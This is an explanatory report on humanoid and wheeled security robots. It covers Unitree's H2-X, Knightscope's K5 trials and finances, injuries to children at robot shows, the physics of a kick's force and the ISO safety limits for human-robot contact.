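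Once the robot touched the attacker, its recorded movement would no longer fit the situation. A person being held twists, drops to the floor or hits back, and a motion-tracking controller may respond badly. In a typical design, each motor applies more torque the further its joint is from the target angle. Suppose a motor adds 100 newton-metres for every radian of error, and somebody's chest stops the arm half a radian short. The motor then applies 50 newton-metres, which is 100 newtons at the end of a half-metre arm. It keeps pushing because the controller handles the chest like any other disturbance. Engineers can limit the force or train the robot to yield on contact. But a robot that yields too easily can't hold anyone, and the right amount of force depends on who the person is and what they are doing.

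Wang described part of this difficulty himself at the Hangzhou conference on the day of the fall. He said that a robot may not be able to carry out a model's instruction accurately, and that contact with objects is especially difficult because the sensors and motors can both be slightly off. In August he had said that movements can go wrong in "the last few centimeters or millimeters", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. He also acknowledged that Unitree's robots were less efficient than human workers and needed retraining for every new task. Attackers don't act the same way every time, so a robot that needs this retraining is far from being able to handle them.

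### Wang's forecasts

Wang still expects a breakthrough, by which he means a robot passing his 80% test for everyday tasks, but his estimate of when it will come has changed a great deal. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports Wang's forecasts from 2025 and August 2026, and Global Times reports the one from October.

| When Wang spoke | His estimate | Years this implies |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Within five years at the latest | By 2030 |
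| 20 August 2026 | Two to three years at the fastest, five or even ten at the slowest | 2028 to 2036 |
| 22 October 2026 | As early as next year, most likely within one to three years | 2027 to 2029 |

In about 14 months, his latest date went from 2030 to 2036 and then to 2029. 观察者网 connects the October forecast with the release of GPT-6, OpenAI's new language model, after which Wang saw signs that AI for physical tasks was close to a breakthrough. Better models are a good reason to revise a forecast, but an estimate that moves by seven years in two months must be very uncertain, and Wang's company would profit if customers and investors believed it.

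But he gave his most cautious estimate the day after Unitree's shares began trading, when optimism would have been more convenient, which suggests that he doesn't simply forecast whatever is good for the share price.

Wang also expects robots to spread faster in commercial services than in homes or factories. Guarding a lobby is a commercial service, so that forecast is mildly encouraging for supporters of robot guards.

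### Who buys the robots, and the risks Unitree admits

In its draft prospectus, Unitree lists research, application development, teaching, cultural performances and "smart services" as uses for its humanoids, and names universities, research institutes and technology companies as typical customers. Guarding is not among these uses, though the company lists inspection and firefighting as uses for its robots in general, which include four-legged ones.

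Humanoids brought in 868 million yuan in 2025, or 52% of Unitree's main revenue, up from 2% in 2023. The company shipped more than 5,500 of them in 2025, at an average of less than 158,000 yuan each, compared with 199,000 yuan for an H2.

The research firm IDC, cited by 观察者网, counted almost 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Research, education, performances and data collection for governments still made up 69% of them, down from 83.8% in 2025. Other uses are growing, but these figures don't show whether security is among them.

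Some of the risks Unitree lists in its prospectus are especially relevant to guard work, although companies have to disclose nearly everything that could go wrong and a long list doesn't mean they are in trouble. Unitree says nobody has yet proved the battery life, computing speed and durability of humanoid robots on a large scale, and that their ability to make decisions and adapt to non-standard situations is still immature. It also warns that regulation, industry standards and public acceptance could slow sales. Yet Unitree claims, in a letter to investors in the same document, to have made breakthroughs in how well its humanoids withstand impacts and falls. Both statements can be true, since a robot may withstand falls much better than its predecessors but still not well enough for a fight.

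Unitree also warns that it relies mainly on contractors' workers for assembly, and that quality problems could increase if their skills or working standards fall short. Nothing connects this with the leg that came off in Hangzhou, but anyone buying a fleet of robot guards would need to ask about it.

The most useful part of the document distinguishes between what Unitree calls the robot's "cerebellum" and its "brain". The cerebellum, which Unitree builds into all its robots, is the software for balance and movement. The brain is the software that is supposed to understand the surroundings, recognise what people intend and decide what to do. Unitree started to invest more in the brain only in 2024. By the end of 2025, it was testing its own general-purpose version in places such as its factory, but had not yet used it in its products on a large scale. This admission is more credible than a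 launch video because a company has little reason to understate its technology to investors.

The draft dates from several months before the H2-X, and Unitree may have made progress since then. It also plans to spend more on research, having set aside 2.0 billion of the 4.2 billion yuan it wanted to invest from the share sale for work on AI models for robots. Its total research budget in 2025 was 145 million yuan.

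## Robots already on patrol

Several American companies have rented out robots for guard work since about 2015. The best-known models have wheels and no arms. They have worked in a shopping centre, a park, a subway station and an airport, so their record is better evidence about everyday guard work than a launch video.

### The K5

The Silicon Valley company Knightscope makes the K5, an egg-shaped robot about 1.5 metres tall. The model in a California shopping centre in 2016 weighed 300 pounds (136 kg), and the one New York's police used in 2023 weighed 400 pounds (181 kg). Sommerfeldt reported in the New York Daily News that the New York robot scanned its surroundings with four cameras. Officials expected it to deter crime and give the police live surveillance data.

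The K5 is autonomous in that it drives itself, but people still judge what its cameras pick up and decide whether to send someone. In its results for 2025, Knightscope (2026) described its remote monitoring as "human-in-the-loop", meaning that a person takes part.

The K5 can't hold or block anyone the way a guard can. WABC's *NYPD security robot that patrolled Times Square subway station* (2024) noted that the robot has no hands. Its job is to observe and report, and to deter people by being seen.

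Adams also promoted the K5 as cheap, saying that it cost $9 an hour to lease and needed no bathroom or meal breaks, according to JOLT Digest's *Under the Watchful, Unblinking Eye*, an article from a Harvard law journal. Human guards in the United States earn about $40,000 a year on average, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. That is about $19 an hour for a 40-hour week. San Antonio's airport considered a one-year lease at $21,000, which works out at $2.40 an hour if the robot runs day and night, but $9 an hour if it runs about 45 hours a week. The hourly price therefore depends heavily on how much of the time the robot is useful.

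### The collision with a toddler

In July 2016, a K5 security robot hit a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Farber, 2016) quotes his mother as saying that the robot struck his head and he fell down. His parents said it then ran over him. He had a swollen foot and a scraped leg but was otherwise fine, according to an article republished in the AI Incident Database (2016).

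Knightscope called it a "freakish accident". According to the company's account, quoted by 404 Media, the robot veered to avoid the boy, but he ran backwards into it. In both accounts the robot touched him, and the main difference is who ran into whom. The robot's recordings might settle this, but even the company's version isn't reassuring, because toddlers change direction without warning and a robot steering around one can't reliably predict where the child will go. Stopping until the boy had gone would have been safer.

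The boy's parents also said a guard at the shopping centre had told them that this K5 had already hurt another child that month. Knightscope doesn't address this second-hand claim in its statement as 404 Media reports it. The centre took its K5s out of service while it investigated, according to The Mercury News' *Stanford Shopping Center* (2016).

The K5's job didn't require touching anyone, but it injured a bystander. Much of the danger came from its weight. If its 136 kg were spread evenly over four wheels, each would carry 34 kg, about three times the weight of a toddler. An H2 weighs half as much as that K5 but would fall from a greater height.

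### Times Square

New York's police put a K5 in the Times Square subway station in the autumn of 2023 for a two-month trial on the overnight shift. The trial ended in early December. In February 2024, Sommerfeldt reported that the robot had spent the following two months in storage, although the city still had an active contract for it.

The K5 did little on its own in the subway. Kelvin Caines, a security officer, told the New York Times that the police would "never let it do anything" and that he rarely saw it away from its charger. Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot* adds that a police officer often stood next to it, partly to prevent vandalism. Knightscope objected to reports that the police had retired the robot for good, and the mayor's office said it was considering where to use it next. 404 Media reported that the city let the programme lapse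 in 2024.

The escort undermines the mayor's argument about cost. Police officers earn roughly twice as much as guards, about $38 an hour by 404 Media's figures. A $9-an-hour robot with an officer beside it therefore costs $47 an hour, while the officer could have patrolled the station alone for $38. The escort might have been needed only until the public got used to the machine, but the trial ended before anyone could find out.

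### How other trials ended

Proof News, a non-profit newsroom working with 404 Media, found at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015 and confirmed that at least 13 had ended. Its reporters searched news articles and contacted the customers. This method probably misses robots in warehouses that never make the news, and some of the 13 were pilots that reached their scheduled end. The count is still a bad sign for the industry, because satisfied customers usually renew.

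Dublin, Ohio, planned to use a K5 in a park for two years but stopped in May 2026, after less than ten months. The robot had not identified any crimes or led to any tickets or arrests, and a spokeswoman said that it "did not fully meet our operational needs". The lack of arrests is weak evidence that the robot was ineffective, since the park may have had little crime to find or the robot may have deterred it. The city's decision not to keep the robot is stronger evidence, because the city knew the park.

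San Antonio's airport ran a more telling test in 2024, when it gave a Knightscope robot ordinary guard tasks for a month, including scanning badges and responding to door alarms. The robot struggled with badges, communication and navigation, and it didn't respond efficiently to alarms. After the trial, the airport decided not to lease the robot.

In Tempe, Arizona, a wheeled robot from another company, Daxbot, failed to deter a man named Adam Pioth. It told him to leave the premises, but he posted a video of himself outwitting it and kept visiting. After a while, he said, the robots stopped shouting at him and only paused, looked at him and rolled on slowly. He had learned that the robot's orders were not enforced, though one man's visits prove little about how the general public would respond.

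Salem, Oregon, seemed to have better results. In a three-month pilot, three Daxbots photographed cars that broke the rules in a parking garage and recorded their number plates. Complaints about the garage were "drastically down" afterwards. The city had also installed traffic-calming devices, though, and a police sergeant said he couldn't tell whether the robots or the devices had made the difference. A second garage with the same devices and no robots would have helped separate the two effects.

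### Knightscope buys a guard company

In 2025, Knightscope lost $33.8 million on revenue of $11.3 million. Even before research and administration expenses, its products and services cost $4.8 million more to provide than customers paid for them.

On 27 February 2026, Knightscope, the best-known American maker of robot guards, bought Event Risk, a human guard company with more than 400 workers. According to Knightscope's *CEO Letter · Q1 2026* (2026), it now sells robots, software and guards under a single agreement. Revenue in the second quarter rose to $9.0 million from $2.7 million a year earlier, which Knightscope (2026) attributed to its first full quarter of owning Event Risk.

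The guards haven't made Knightscope profitable. In the third quarter, it lost $11.8 million on revenue of $8.7 million, and it ended September with $6.8 million in cash. On 2 December, Knightscope (2026) announced plans to cut its operating cash costs by about $24 million a year and use less than $5 million of cash per quarter. At $5 million a quarter, its September cash would last about four months without new money. 404 Media seems to be mistaken in saying that the company is $273 million in debt. Knightscope's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its filing for the first quarter, lists $4.6 million of debt and $237.3 million of accumulated losses, which shareholders have mostly paid for already.

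Knightscope had 434 clients, and its robots had operated autonomously for more than 4.4 million hours. That equals about 500 robots running for a year, which is good evidence that the machines can keep running. The client count includes customers for the company's guards and emergency telephones, and neither figure measures whether the robots prevented any crime.

The company has also started manufacturing a new robot, the K7, and in August it expected the first deployments by the end of 2026. A better machine could fix the navigation trouble in San Antonio, but it seems less likely to replace the guards from the firm Knightscope has just bought. Knightscope's chief executive, William Santana Li, told Proof News that neither technology nor people can do everything, but that the combination can be very powerful.

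### Police and patrol robots in China

Chinese police have taken humanoids onto the street. In early 2025, videos from Shenzhen showed officers walking with a PM01, a humanoid made by the local company EngineAI and about as tall as a ten-year-old. It wore a police vest, waved and shook hands with passers-by. Like Unitree's launch video, the footage isn't evidence that the robot acted autonomously. The robot was a friendly presence, and the officers were there to do the police work.

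A robot doesn't need a human shape to use force. Police in Wenzhou, in eastern China, tried out the RT-G, a heavy ball-shaped robot, in late 2024. Its maker advertises that it can be equipped with net launchers and tear gas. Press coverage focused on the robot's capabilities rather than on any actual use against suspects.

The most ambitious plan for humanoids in a security role came from Fangchenggang, a port city in Guangxi on the border with Vietnam. In November 2025, the Shenzhen robot maker UBTech won a contract there worth 264 million yuan (about $37 million) for its Walker S2. The news site ForkLog, citing the South China Morning Post, wrote that the robots would guide travellers, manage crowds, patrol, carry out inspections and help with logistics at border checkpoints. TechRadar's *UBTech strikes deal with China to assist at border crossings* gave a similar list.

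But KrASIA's *UBTech lands major contract* describes the same sum as payment for a centre that collects data and tests humanoids, plus an AI education project. Both accounts can be true if the centre sends some of its robots to the border for trials. ForkLog calls the border work a pilot and names a local humanoid robotics centre as the customer. In that case, most of the money may be for training robots rather than for guarding. People at such centres typically teleoperate robots to record training data.

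UBTech also announced a similar contract, worth 159 million yuan, for a data collection centre in Zigong, in Sichuan province. Together, the Fangchenggang and Zigong projects made up 38% of the 1.1 billion yuan of orders that KrASIA reported for the 2025 Walker series.

UBTech says that the Walker S2 can understand intentions, plan tasks and detect and handle anomalies on its own. If it can do this reliably among travellers, it already has many of the abilities a guard robot needs. But the company made this claim about an industrial robot, and in a factory an anomaly may be a misplaced box. The reported border duties don't include holding or searching people, and they are only plans, so they don't show how well the robots performed.

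Patrolling industrial sites is a more modest use. Shanghai Municipal Government's *From firefighting to patrol* (2025) describes Piaoqi, a legged robot built by a state-owned research institute to inspect industrial parks and power facilities. Piaoqi plans its own route, avoids obstacles, records data at set times and raises an alert when it detects something unusual. Several can divide the work without getting in each other's way. This is more autonomy than the Shenzhen videos show, but Piaoqi uses it only to observe and report. A battery charge lasts two to four hours outdoors.

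### What arms and legs add

The best argument for a humanoid guard is that workplaces have stairs, door handles and lift buttons designed for people. A K5 can't follow a trespasser up a staircase or through a closed door. A humanoid could in principle use the whole building without any changes to it.

But a robot can have legs or arms without a human shape. The New York police leased a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics that could climb stairs, and returned it in 2021 after a public outcry over surveillance. The Shanghai government's article also describes Centaur, which has two arms on a base that combines wheels with legs. Its developers intended it for firefighting and public security incidents. It can cross stairs and rubble, turn valves and lift more than 12 kg with its upper body, and it runs for over four hours on a charge. A machine like this keeps most of the practical advantages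 of a humanoid and can use its wheels on flat floors, where walking wastes energy.

The owner can also change the building. Automatic openers on six doors and a radio link to the lift may well cost less than a humanoid, and they will still work while the robot is being repaired. Changing the building is less attractive when it is old and has many staircases, or when a company needs to move its robot between sites.

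Body shape wasn't the main cause of the failures in the American trials. In San Antonio, the robot had trouble with navigation, badges and communication, none of which legs would have fixed. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told Proof News that AI systems can perform "miserably" in situations outside their training data. A humanoid could go to more places, so it would encounter more of these situations.

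Fixed cameras are the harder competitor for a robot that only observes. Suppose a robot walks a 1,200-metre round at one metre per second. Each lap takes 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes, and the robot can see any given spot for 20 seconds per lap. If someone spends two minutes breaking into a car at that spot, the chance that the robot sees any of it is (20 + 120) ÷ 1,200, or about 12%. A camera on a pole would record the whole break-in. The robot does better against a burglar who stays for an hour, and it can look behind a parked lorry that blocks the camera's view.

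Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Proof News that security robots were "more optics than results", though he accepted that their visible cameras can sometimes deter crime. A humanoid may look more likely to step in than an egg-shaped robot on wheels, but if it isn't allowed to, regular visitors can find that out, as Pioth did. The human shape therefore adds most to physical intervention, the one kind of guard work that none of the American or Chinese patrols described here has recorded a robot using on a suspect.

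### How many robots one post needs

The Chinese commenters who hoped a single humanoid could watch a house assumed that it never needs a break. Staffing a post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sick leave. A robot isn't limited to a 40-hour week, but it does have to charge.

If a robot works for E hours and then charges for C hours, it is on duty for E ÷ (E + C) of the time. The post therefore needs (E + C) ÷ E robots, rounded up. For E, the table uses Unitree's figures of eight hours for a standing H2-X and three for the H2. Unitree hasn't published a charging time for the H2-X, so the charging times below are assumptions. The table doesn't include the time spent walking to the charger.

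| Time to recharge | Robots needed at 8 hours per charge | Robots needed at 3 hours per charge |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes (battery swap) | 1, with three short gaps a day | 1, with eight short gaps a day |
| 2 hours | 2 | 2 |
| 4 hours | 2 | 3 |
| 8 hours | 2 | 4 |
| 10 hours | 3 | 5 |

At least one humanoid, the Walker S2, can change its own battery. TechRadar reports that the swap takes under three minutes, and *UBTech secures large humanoid robots order* (Chen, 2025) describes the robot as capable of working 24 hours a day. If the H2-X could do the same, one robot with a few spare batteries might cover a post until the robot broke down.

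Without battery swaps, two robots are enough for a standing guard across a wide range of charging times. But if one breaks, the other can cover only 80% of the day when charging takes two hours, and half the day when it takes eight.

### What the robots would cost

The H2-X has no announced price, so this comparison uses the standard H2's price of 199,000 yuan. It assumes that two robots cover the post, last three years and need annual maintenance costing 15% of their price. It also assumes that one person remotely supervises ten such posts around the clock, and that a guard or supervisor costs the employer 6,000 yuan a month, including social insurance. That wage is a round number for illustration, and pay varies widely between Chinese cities.

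Two robots cost 398,000 yuan, or about 133,000 a year over three years. Maintenance adds about 60,000 and the post's share of supervisors' pay about 30,000, for a total of roughly 223,000 yuan a year. Electricity would add only a few thousand. The 4.2 guards cost about 302,000 a year. The robots save 26% on these assumptions, but small changes to the assumptions can remove the saving.

| Change to the assumptions | Robots, yuan per year | Guards, yuan per year |
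|---|---|---|
| None | 223,000 | 302,000 |
| The robots last two years | 289,000 | 302,000 |
| Each robot costs twice as much | 415,000 | 302,000 |
| Guards and supervisors work 60 hours a week for the same pay | 213,000 | 202,000 |
| A guard stands next to the robot at all times | 495,000 | 302,000 |

Under the original assumptions, robots are cheaper than people only where a guard costs more than about 4,240 yuan a month. They would therefore make most sense in rich cities and at posts where one supervisor can look after ten of them. A robot that raised a false alarm every few minutes would need far more supervision.

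The comparison also favors the robots because it treats an hour of standing as equal to an hour of a guard's work. A guard can talk to a lost visitor, help someone who has fainted or walk an angry customer to the door. If the job only involves watching, 20,000 yuan worth of cameras with the same lifetime, maintenance rate and supervisors would cost about 40,000 yuan a year, less than a fifth of the price of the two humanoids.

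## A child kicked at a show in Xinjiang

Hardly any humanoids work as guards yet, so most of the evidence about how they behave among strangers comes from shows. Such shows have become a large business in China. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), an article in the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), cites an estimate that robot rental was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and would pass 10 billion in 2026. Many of the robots perform martial arts, often with children watching up close.

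### The kick in Urumqi

On 1 June 2026, Children's Day in China, a humanoid robot performed a kung fu routine at an amusement park in the botanical garden of Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. It threw a few punches, spun round and kicked a boy in the abdomen. The boy was of kindergarten age and had leaned in close to the robot, according to *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026), a South Korean newspaper article that cites the news agency Yonhap. He clutched his stomach and crouched in pain.

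The robot was probably a Unitree G1, which is about 1.3 metres tall. Lim writes that Chinese outlets identified it as a G1, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* says only that this is likely.

The boy must have been within reach of the robot's leg, so he was probably less than a metre away, though none of the reports gives the distance. The footage shows children and adults standing around the robot, according to East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park*. 中国新闻周刊 reports that there was no hard barrier.

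RT en Español, the Spanish service of a Russian state broadcaster, reports in *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) that the boy's parents said staff were operating the robot. Kowal's *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (2026) describes a pre-programmed routine. Both accounts may be right, because an operator can start a routine with a controller and leave the robot to replay it. If the boy leaned in after the spin had begun, the operator had well under a second to react.

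The organisers said the boy had no serious injuries and did not need to stay in hospital, according to Kowal. His mother agreed that he wasn't seriously hurt but complained that staff were slow to react, according to a Shanghai Daily post quoted in NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*. *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026), by the Hong Kong broadcaster TVB News, reports that the parents went to the police and that critics faulted the park for not apologising. None of these reports includes a statement from Unitree about the kick.

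### Other injuries at shows

A worse injury happened on 12 November 2025 at a science museum in Xiangyang, in Hubei province, but it attracted wide attention only in August 2026. 第一财经's *5岁女童被机器人踢掉4颗牙、面部缝3针，家属索赔15万元* (2026) describes what the mother of a five-year-old girl saw on the museum's surveillance footage. A robot controlled by staff approached, took two steps forward, raised its leg and spun. Its foot hit the girl's upper lip. She lost four front teeth and needed three stitches.

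The company that ran the show confirmed to 中国新闻周刊 that Unitree had made the robot, but the article doesn't name the model. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance, and one of its officials said the operator was still in training. The parties argued about compensation for nine months before settling on undisclosed terms.

One commenter quoted by NDTV blamed the boy in Urumqi for not moving away when others did. That criticism doesn't apply to the incident in Xiangyang, where the robot approached a girl who was standing still.

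The G1's part in other reported injuries from 2026 is less certain:

- In March, a dancing robot hit a child in the face with its arm and carried on. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), an AI-generated summary, names no maker. Lim calls the robot a G1 but places the accident in Shanxi, a neighbouring province with a very similar name.
- Landymore mentions a G1 that hit a man in the nose. Malayil, in *Unitree G1 humanoid robot kicks child during public demonstration in China*, adds, at least in an online summary of the article, that the robot had lost its balance during a performance earlier in the year.
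- Also in March, a robot doing martial arts in a shopping centre in Linyi, in Shandong province, hit a boy who had climbed over the safety line. 第一财经 doesn't name the maker.
- In February, a robot in Chengdu left its planned path and knocked over an elderly spectator, who suffered bruises. 中国新闻周刊 gives its height as about 1.6 metres, which is too tall for a G1.

These cases don't show how often robots hurt people. China had 153,000 companies connected with robot rental in April, according to 第一财经, so many shows may have had no accident. But minor accidents probably go unreported. A former rental worker told 第一财经 that a colleague's robot had bumped into children during performances.

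### Why the robot kept going

If the robot in Urumqi was replaying a recorded kick, its movement wouldn't have changed when the boy stepped into range. The Linyi rental company described the same limitation when it said its robot couldn't break off a movement in time once it had received the command.

In May, a robot at a school sports day in Xinjiang tripped, fell over and kept kicking while the performers around it backed away, according to NDTV. The report mentions no injuries.

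Adding a camera would solve only part of the problem. A robot in the middle of a spinning kick is turning on one leg, so it can't just freeze, and cutting the power could drop it onto the child. Engineers would have to train the robot to break off every movement safely, for example by pulling in the raised foot and setting it down, and the robot would need enough time to do this.

The distance this requires is roughly

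d = r + (v₁ + v₂) × t

where r is the reach of the foot, v₁ is the speed of the child running in, v₂ is the speed of the robot moving towards the child, and t is the time the robot needs to notice the child and stop. With a reach of 0.7 metres, a child running at 3 metres per second and a stopping time of half a second, a robot kicking on the spot needs 2.2 metres. If it also advances at 1 metre per second, as a robot might when taking two steps before a kick, it needs 2.7. Unitree's advice to stay two to three metres away from the H2-X is therefore sensible, at least for a robot that can stop that quickly. For one that can't stop at all, only a barrier or an attentive operator would help.

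ZDNet Korea's *뇌 달린 로봇, 스스로 판단해 주먹 날린다* (2026) reports that Unitree presented a humanoid in September that predicts an opponent's movements and fights without remote control. A robot like this might use the same information to avoid hitting someone. But a single opponent is much easier to follow than a crowd of children who run about and block the robot's view of one another.

### Remedies a guard can't use

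Zhou Di, a senior engineer in the Chinese science ministry's pool of experts, told 第一财经 that organisers should put hard barriers around any robot that kicks or swings its arms. He also wanted a set viewing distance, compulsory limits on torque and range of movement, an emergency stop within easy reach and trained operators. He warned against relying on the robot to detect danger, because people can block its sensors and it may not reliably avoid moving obstacles. Many shows don't reduce the robot's torque or range of movement, he said, because the aim is to impress the audience.

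The manager of an amusement park told 中国新闻周刊 that his staff clear people away before a robot makes any large movement and assign an operator and a safety attendant to every show. Beijing's economic development zone is testing a permit system for commercial robot shows that includes safety officers and electronic fences, according to 第一财经.

A robot guard could work under nearly all of these restrictions if it only observed and reported, but not if it had to reach an attacker.

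| Remedy | Robot that observes and reports | Robot that stops an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Two to three metres of distance | Can usually keep it | Must give it up |
| Hard barrier | Can work behind one at a fixed post | Must give it up |
| Halting when a person comes close | Can keep it | Must ignore the attacker but still halt for everyone else |
| Speed limit | Can keep it | Must relax it to catch someone running |
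| Torque limit | Can keep it | Must relax it to hold a strong adult |

The halting rule is the hardest to adapt. An attacker and a victim may be touching, so the robot would have to ignore one person and stop for another a few centimetres away. If the victim moved into the path of its arm, the robot would have to notice and pull back within a fraction of a second.

A robot that only blocked a doorway could keep its speed and torque limits, because it would rely largely on its weight and wouldn't need to hit anyone. This might be a useful compromise where there is just one door, but an attacker could still push the robot over, and it couldn't help a victim on the attacker's side of the door.

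### The figure of 100 newtons

Lim says, without giving a source, that a G1 kicks with a force of about 100 newtons, and compares this to the impact of a 10 kg object. A 10 kg object exerts about 98 newtons at rest and far more when dropped on someone's foot, so the comparison describes a steady push rather than an impact.

The number may have started as a torque figure. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) repeats a report that the G1's joints can produce over 100 newton-metres. Someone could have dropped the "metres", but there is no proof of this. The two figures don't match even for a steady push, because 100 newton-metres at the hip gives about 167 newtons at the end of a 60 cm leg.

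In a steady push, the force depends on how hard the motor can turn the joint. In a short impact, most of it comes from the motion that the leg already has. The average force is

F = m × v ÷ t

where m is the moving mass behind the foot, v is the speed at which the foot hits and t is the time it takes to stop. The moving mass is less than the weight of the whole robot, since the rest of the body is only loosely connected to the foot through the joints. A stiff leg puts more of the body's mass behind the kick.

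Unitree hasn't published the moving mass or foot speed of a G1 kick, so this example uses plausible values of 3 kg and 5 metres per second. If the foot slows evenly, the stopping time is twice the stopping distance divided by the initial speed.

| Distance the foot sinks in | Contact time | Average force |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 cm | 0.15 seconds | 100 newtons |
| 10 cm | 0.04 seconds | 375 newtons |
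| 5 cm | 0.02 seconds | 750 newtons |
| 2 cm | 0.008 seconds | 1,875 newtons |

The average force would be as low as 100 newtons only if the foot sank 37.5 cm into the boy, which is more than the thickness of his body. For a kick to the belly, 5 to 10 cm is more realistic, which gives an average of several hundred newtons. The peak force is about one and a half times the average if the force rises and falls smoothly. If the boy weighed 20 kg, his recoil would lower all these numbers by about 13%.

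The kick in Urumqi could still have had a force of about 100 newtons, if it was a glancing blow or if the foot was moving at 2.6 metres per second and stopped over 10 cm. A robot has no single "kicking force", because the same kick can be several times as forceful against a shin, where the foot stops almost at once, as against a belly. Safety standards for robots that work beside people therefore set separate limits for pressing and for hitting, and for different parts of the body.

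Over the same stopping distance, doubling the speed of a robot's foot quadruples the force of its kick, while doubling the moving mass only doubles the force. Limiting a robot's speed is therefore a very effective way to protect bystanders, but it also hinders chasing an attacker more than any other limit. The H2 weighs about twice as much as a G1, so if its leg is heavier in the same proportion, its kick would be about twice as forceful at the same speed.

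Lim also cites unnamed experts who warned that such a kick could cause a small child severe pain and, in some cases, damage internal organs. If the force was several times higher than 100 newtons, the risk of injury was greater and the boy was luckier than the article suggests.

### The rescue of the child dummy

In the launch video, the H2-X knocks the child dummy clear of the car on purpose. Suppose again that the robot weighs 70 kg, like the H2, and hits a 20 kg child at 3 metres per second.

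If the robot and child move off together, they travel at about 2.3 metres per second. If they bounce apart without losing any energy, the child leaves at about 4.7 metres per second and the robot slows to 1.7. A child's body is soft, so a real collision would probably be closer to the first case. But the robot could push with its arms as they collide, which would increase the child's speed in either case.

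The dummy may make the scene look worse than it would be with a real child. Unitree hasn't said how much the dummy weighs, but at 5 kg it would take off at 2.8 to 5.6 metres per second and fly further than a heavier child would.

As the child falls, their head takes about 0.45 seconds to drop one metre. In that time the child also travels sideways, by one metre at the lower speed and just over two at the higher one. On a flat pavement the sideways motion mostly scrapes the skin, but if the child's head hits a wall or a lamp post at 4.7 metres per second, the impact is as bad as a drop of 1.1 metres onto the same surface.

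If the head stops within 5 mm on concrete, its average deceleration is about 200 times gravity, compared with 20 times on a soft surface that gives way by 5 cm. Children often fall on pavements and most get up again, so Landymore went too far in treating brain damage as a near certainty. But a child hit from the side by a robot may not manage to put out their hands, as a child who trips usually can.

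A 1,500 kg car moving at walking pace (1.4 metres per second) would knock the same child away at 1.4 to 2.8 metres per second, and the child would fall from the same height. On these assumptions, the robot hits harder than any car travelling slower than about 8.5 km/h.

The best argument for the dive is that each of the car's wheels carries nearly 400 kg. Even a small chance of a wheel rolling over the child would justify a violent push if nothing gentler could prevent it.

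A robot could probably get a child out of the way of a slow car with something gentler than a kick. A driver who takes one second to react can stop from walking pace in about 1.5 metres. If the driver hasn't seen the child, a car 3 metres away at that speed will arrive in 2.1 seconds. If the child has to move 1.2 metres to get clear, a robot already standing beside them could lead them away at 0.6 metres per second, slower than a normal walk. At 30 km/h, the car would arrive in 0.36 seconds and the child would have to move at 3.3 metres per second, so a violent shove would be the only option.

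Bringing a 20 kg child up to 0.6 metres per second over half a second takes an average force of 24 newtons, about as much as holding a 2.4 kg bag. Knocking the child to 2.3 metres per second in a twentieth of a second takes about 930 newtons, nearly 40 times as much.

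## Safety standards for robots that must balance

Factories have had to protect people from robots for decades, and their rules are much more exact than those at amusement parks. Many of these rules come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but manufacturers often use them to show that a machine is safe.

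### Distance, speed and force

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares its 2011 and 2025 editions. The part on installing robots now includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for workplaces that people and robots share.

The simplest protection is a fence. Without one, sensors can measure how far away people are, and the robot can stop before it reaches them. The safe distance depends on how fast the robot and the person are moving and how long the robot takes to stop. If a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake, it must start to react when a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second is 1.1 metres away. For a person running at 5 metres per second, the distance is 2.8 metres. Both distances need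 an added margin for sensor errors.

Another protection is to limit the robot's speed. ISO 10218 defines "reduced speed" as at most 250 millimetres per second. A guard robot walking at that speed would need 40 seconds to cross a 10-metre lobby.

The last method allows the robot to touch people but limits the force. ISO/TS 15066 sets these limits for 29 regions of the body, both for pressing on a trapped body part and for a short impact from which the person can recoil.

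According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" because safety depends on the whole application. An arm that is harmless holding a sponge may be dangerous holding a blade. By this reasoning, the H2-X would need separate assessments for guarding a quiet lobby and a crowded station, because no single test could show that it was safe as a guard everywhere.

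### How much force a body may take

The table shows three of the limits for sustained pressing listed in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023). For short impacts, ISO/TS 15066 allows about twice as much force on the chest and abdomen but gives no higher limit for the face.

| Body region | Sustained pressing | Short impact |
|---|---|---|
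| Face | 65 newtons | No higher limit |
| Abdomen | 110 newtons | 220 newtons |
| Chest | 140 newtons | 280 newtons |

The limits are based mainly on a University of Mainz study described by Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. Researchers pressed slowly on different parts of the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. The study included no children. According to its catalogue entry, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices -- Collaborative robots* (2016) does not apply to non-industrial robots, although its principles can be useful elsewhere.

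The limits are meant to keep contact from causing pain, but *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, a 2022 experiment, found that pain began below them. People reached the most pain they could bear above the limits, and even then very few had minor bruises. The experiment used the third quartile as its representative value, as is usual in this field, so three-quarters of the subjects had begun to feel pain by the time the force reached that value. ISO has started work on a successor with new data on the body's tolerance, which DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, a German project notice, dates to June 2025.

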